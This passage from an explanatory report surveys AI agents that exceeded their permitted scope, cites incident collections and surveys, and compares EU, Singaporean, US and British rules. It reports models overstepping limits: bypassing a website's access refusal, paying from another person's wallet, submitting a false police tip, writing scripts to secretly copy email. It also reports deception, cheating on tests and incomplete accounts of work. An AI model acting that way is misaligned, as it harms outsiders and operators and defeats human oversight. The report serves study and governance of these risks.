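In one case from the same disclosure, the limit was clear, but a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

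OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes one in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. Both models noticed they might be going beyond their scope, questioning in their written reasoning whether the action was permissible or ethical, but went ahead.

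On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context was reset. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection but is uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, partly over concerns about scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in telling users what work it had done. Anthropic had noted that its newest model behaved best in its three incidents, but cautioned that they were not a controlled comparison. The Astra decision is a further reason not to assume that newer models will stay within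 scope more reliably.

### How common are out-of-scope actions?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, keeps a public collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, so an honest mistake, or a sale under a misunderstood permission, would presumably not qualify. According to Mint, the collection had 44 incidents by May 2026, before the summer's intrusions.

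The 44 incidents came from three sources:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR chose the most interesting after a quick review and left out many others, although it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
- 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
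- Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR excluded tests designed to provoke misconduct. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but the agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs in any of them. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught them all. That finding partly reflects how METR collected the cases, since an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to be included.

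The collection can't show which company's models overstep most. Anthropic's documents account for almost half of it, perhaps because Anthropic publishes more detail. METR also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to help score the severity of the incidents, seven of which came from the report on that model. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

Other collections use different rules for which cases to include. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches open sources for real incidents of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that doesn't occur in practice. One collection may have a larger total than another because it uses a broader definition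 or a more thorough search.

Surveys can include companies that don't publish their incidents. In August 2026, Enterprise Management Associates reported that 65% of companies had seen an AI agent act outside its intended scope. Cequence, a security vendor that benefits if companies worry about their agents, commissioned the survey of 202 IT and security leaders. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* adds that 29.2% of the affected companies reported a measurable impact, such as lost money or exposed data. That is about 19% of the whole sample.

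If the 202 leaders were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The wording of the question may matter more. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that another vendor, Salt Security, found that 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action in the past year. That figure is lower even though it includes suspicions.

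Neither METR's collection nor the Cequence survey gives the number of actions the agents took, so neither can establish the rate of out-of-scope actions. Suppose each action has the same independent chance of being out of scope. If each company's agents took 26,000 actions in total, a chance of about one in 25,000 would produce the survey's 65%. If they took only 260, the chance would have to be about one in 250. Some companies may also not have noticed their agents' out-of-scope actions.

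The test reports give the number of runs, but their rates differ widely. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, and in nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 alone. AISI chose a hard task and left the internet open, while Anthropic's total covered many kinds of test. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, security tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Neither figure predicts how often the shop's refund agent would overstep.

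The number of disclosures also doesn't reliably show whether the problem is growing. Anthropic found its first three incidents because another company's disclosure prompted it to look, and it later scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Some incidents become public only through the press. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's response that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

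### The cases compared

These cases can't show how often agents and chatbots go beyond their scope, but they show where the safeguards failed. Automatic monitoring led the operator to the problem in only two of the cases below, Hugging Face and AISI, and in both the agents had already acted against outsiders by then.

| Case | Stated limit | Enforced limit | Who noticed, and when | What happened next |
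|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Refund policy on another web page | None known | The customer, when the airline refused his claim | Tribunal awarded damages |
| New York City | Warnings to users about errors | None that stopped illegal advice | Journalists, after five months | Stronger warnings; shutdown announced in January 2026 |
| Chevrolet dealer | Not known | No tool for completing a sale | The public, from the visitor's posts | Dealer removed the chatbot |
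| Replit | Yes, in capital letters | No | The user, after the deletion | Replit began separating live databases |
| PocketOS | Yes | No; the key allowed deletion | The company, after the deletion | Host recovered the data |
| OpenClaw | Yes, but the agent's memory dropped it | No | The user, during the deletion | Stop commands failed; she ended the program |
| Meta's internal agent | Not known | No approval step that held | Meta; the exposure lasted almost two hours | Meta treated it as a serious security incident |
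| Meta Muse | No; the user had chosen "Always" | Permission system allowed the sale | The user, afterwards | Meta promised a clearer prompt |
| Medicare portal | Not known | The portal's access controls, which failed | OpenAI, which told Australia almost three months later | Tighter isolation; parliamentary scrutiny |
| Hugging Face | Not known | Yes, but agents broke through | OpenAI saw signs in May; an alert came on 19 July | Training pause, new monitoring, lawsuit |
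| Anthropic's three organisations | None on where to look; prompt wrongly said there was no internet | No; the connection was open by mistake | Anthropic, up to three months later | Anthropic stopped its security tests and contacted those affected |
| AISI | No | No; the internet was open on purpose | AISI's general monitoring, after three days | AISI stopped all runs within an hour |
| Philadelphia police | Yes, but it omitted forms | No | Anthropic, after ten weeks | Police found the tip already marked as spam |
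| Epoch AI | No; agents had orders never to give up | Some blocks, which agents tried to get around | Epoch, during the activity | Epoch gave the agents a channel to its staff |

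## What do laws and official guidance require about an agent's permitted scope?

A company that installs an AI agent usually doesn't need approval for what the agent may do. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stated operational design domain, but only for certain uses. The Act's main duties for those uses don't begin until December 2027. Official bodies in Singapore, Australia and the United States have published detailed advice on agents, most of it voluntary. In Great Britain, a self-driving car needs an authorisation that specifies where and when it may drive itself.

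### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose. If a provider advertises an agent that can "run your whole back office", it may have widened the intended purpose beyond what the instructions describe.

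A system's purpose largely determines whether it is *high-risk*. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the assessment of students. Answering complaints about broken cups is not on the list, so the duties in this table would probably not apply to the shop's refund agent.

| Article | Duty for a high-risk system | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Assess the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse | Provider |
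| 13 | Describe the purpose and known risks in the instructions | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and halt it in a "safe state" | Provider |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk | Deployer |
| 43 | Assess conformity again after a substantial modification | Provider |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider |

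The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider therefore can't ignore a likely misuse just because the manual forbids it. The definition doesn't cover an agent that exceeds its scope while someone is using it correctly. The provider would have to treat that as a risk of using the agent as intended, which Article 9 also covers.

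A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving a recruitment agent a new tool that lets it reject applicants without review could qualify, though it might not if the provider had assessed that tool in advance.

### Why a general-purpose agent fits badly

The Act's 2024 text does not mention AI agents, and it assumes that a provider can state what a system is for. With a general-purpose agent, the user decides that with each request. Suppose the online shop opens a warehouse in Dublin, and a manager asks the maintenance agent to rank the job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use that neither the agent's supplier nor the shop had planned for, and nobody has changed any software.

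Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether one sentence from a manager counts as such a change. If it does, the shop would have to document and assess an agent it did not build. The original supplier would normally have to help, but it need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers therefore have a reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, whether or not they block them in software.

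Some duties already apply to the model inside the agent. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them which tasks a model is intended to perform and what uses are acceptable. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. The main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Giving an agent a new password or payment tool involves no training, so the test does not cover such changes, which matter most to an agent's scope.

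### Singapore's advice before deployment

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives more specific advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5. Under the framework, a company should first consider whether to use an agent at all, since a conventional program may do some jobs better. It should weigh how much harm an error could do, which depends on the agent's data, what it can change and whether those changes are reversible. It should also consider factors that make errors more likely, such as a complex task, wide autonomy or exposure to untrusted websites.

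The company should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a set procedure where one exists, and prepare a way to take it offline and contain any damage. IMDA prefers blocking access to a tool over prompting the agent not to use it. Where a limit depends on the model's judgement, IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review.

Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent accountable for it. An employee generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. People should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, and the system can refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it.

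IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything by reflex. It could equally mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The planted errors that Hsu and colleagues recommend would help a company tell the difference.

One of the framework's case studies shows how hard it is to sort actions by risk. The software company Dayos lets its agent handle about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, because it considers them minor and fully reversible. These include password resets and "access requests". The agent is not allowed to handle the riskiest 10%, which include "permission modifications". Granting someone access usually means modifying permissions, so the two categories seem to overlap. Dayos could revoke access it had granted by mistake, but the person might already have copied files.

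Another case study describes a written scope that is enforced by hardware. Before each monthly payroll, a human-resources director at the data company Terminal 3 issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit. This is the company's own account, and the hardware could still allow an incorrect salary payment if it were below the maximum.

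IMDA tells organisations what they "should consider", and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework's first version as guidance. A company does not need a permit from IMDA to launch an agent, though one that ignores the framework may still break other laws, such as those on personal data.

### Checks on each action, and agents nobody controls alone

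The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers agents that act on their own, for instance by making payments or submitting trading orders. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the safeguards have to work in real time because such agents act too fast for people to intervene.

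IMDA's advice on limits is mostly about decisions made before launch, although it also recommends monitoring afterwards. SAFR focuses on assessing each proposed action before it takes effect. Under SAFR, a financial firm also decides what the agent is authorised to do and keeps records for later review. For the refund agent, this would mean checking every payment against the caps and recording why the system allowed it.

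According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what MAS might require in future.

Both frameworks work best when one organisation can set the limits. The Australian government's report by Reid and colleagues uses the three tiers described earlier to examine what happens when no single organisation can. For each risk, the report identifies who could act, or describes the gap if nobody can.

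The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything. It also focuses on failures between agents, so it would be of limited use to a shop whose single agent had deleted the wrong orders.

### What US bank supervisors ask

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use and reviewing its controls.

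A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the score and writes to the customer. Under the footnote, banks should still choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

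The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order directs federal agencies to use for AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework covers what each system may do and access, when a person must approve an action, and how the bank can suspend a system or reverse its actions.

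The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But examiners' questions can influence a bank even without a binding rule. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the three main federal bank regulators were already asking banks what limits they place on agents and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority.

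### NIST's work on identity and incidents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how agents prove their identity and permissions. In an August 2026 post, it warned against lending an agent a person's password, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. It also warned that people may approve an agent's requests reflexively. One alternative NIST mentions is a "flight plan" that people approve in advance and that limits the agent's actions, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post.

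*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed this on 27 October with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, so that a persuasive prompt can't expand those permissions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide.

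NIST and two US security agencies have also defined when an agent has exceeded its limits. Their practices of 16 October, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, use the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls on task scope or human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause an incident by violating one that nobody wrote down. This definition fits cases like the AI Security Institute's tests, in which staff had not thought it necessary to forbid agents from deceiving strangers.

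The definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. If a customer's hidden instruction made the refund agent pay a stranger, the shop would have a security incident but not a control incident. An operator who counted only control incidents would miss some out-of-scope payments.

The AI incident response practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. They include notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms that they are voluntary.

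### Approval under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the intended "locations and circumstances", which the authorisation specifies. The Secretary of State can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act is not yet fully in operation, and in June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for this.

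A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle needs a person ready to take over, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. The immunity ends once the vehicle has signalled them to take over and the time allowed has run out. If nobody on board needs to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

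The Act lets the government require these companies to collect and share information, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The detailed rules will determine whether a company has to report every exit from the authorised conditions.

Approval also gives a regulator something to withdraw, as California's DMV showed when it barred driverless Waymos from freeways. Nobody had approved the envelope of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so there was no permission to suspend. Requiring approval for every agent would be impractical, though, when a single bank has 20,000 employees building agents. A government could license only the most dangerous uses, or it could require companies to publish something like an Agent Reliability Profile and check a sample of the profiles itself.

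The table compares the duties for cars with those for agents.

| Duty | Automated cars in Great Britain | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| State the conditions of use | Binding: the authorisation specifies them | Binding in the EU for high-risk uses, from December 2027; voluntary under the Singaporean and US guidance |
| Obtain approval before use | Binding: a minister decides | No general counterpart; EU providers assess most Annex III systems themselves |
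| Respond safely at the boundary | Binding: the car must be able to cope if a person fails to take over | Partial: people must be able to halt a high-risk system in the EU, but it need not detect every exit |
| Report an exit | Depends on the detailed rules | No general counterpart; the EU requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems |
| Answer for harm | Binding: insurers compensate victims, and companies face penalties | Binding under general law, without a special scheme for agents |

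The last duty has the strongest counterpart because courts can apply ordinary law to a new technology. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt even though no statute mentioned chatbots, but he had to show that the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told him. In Great Britain, someone injured by a self-driving car can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.
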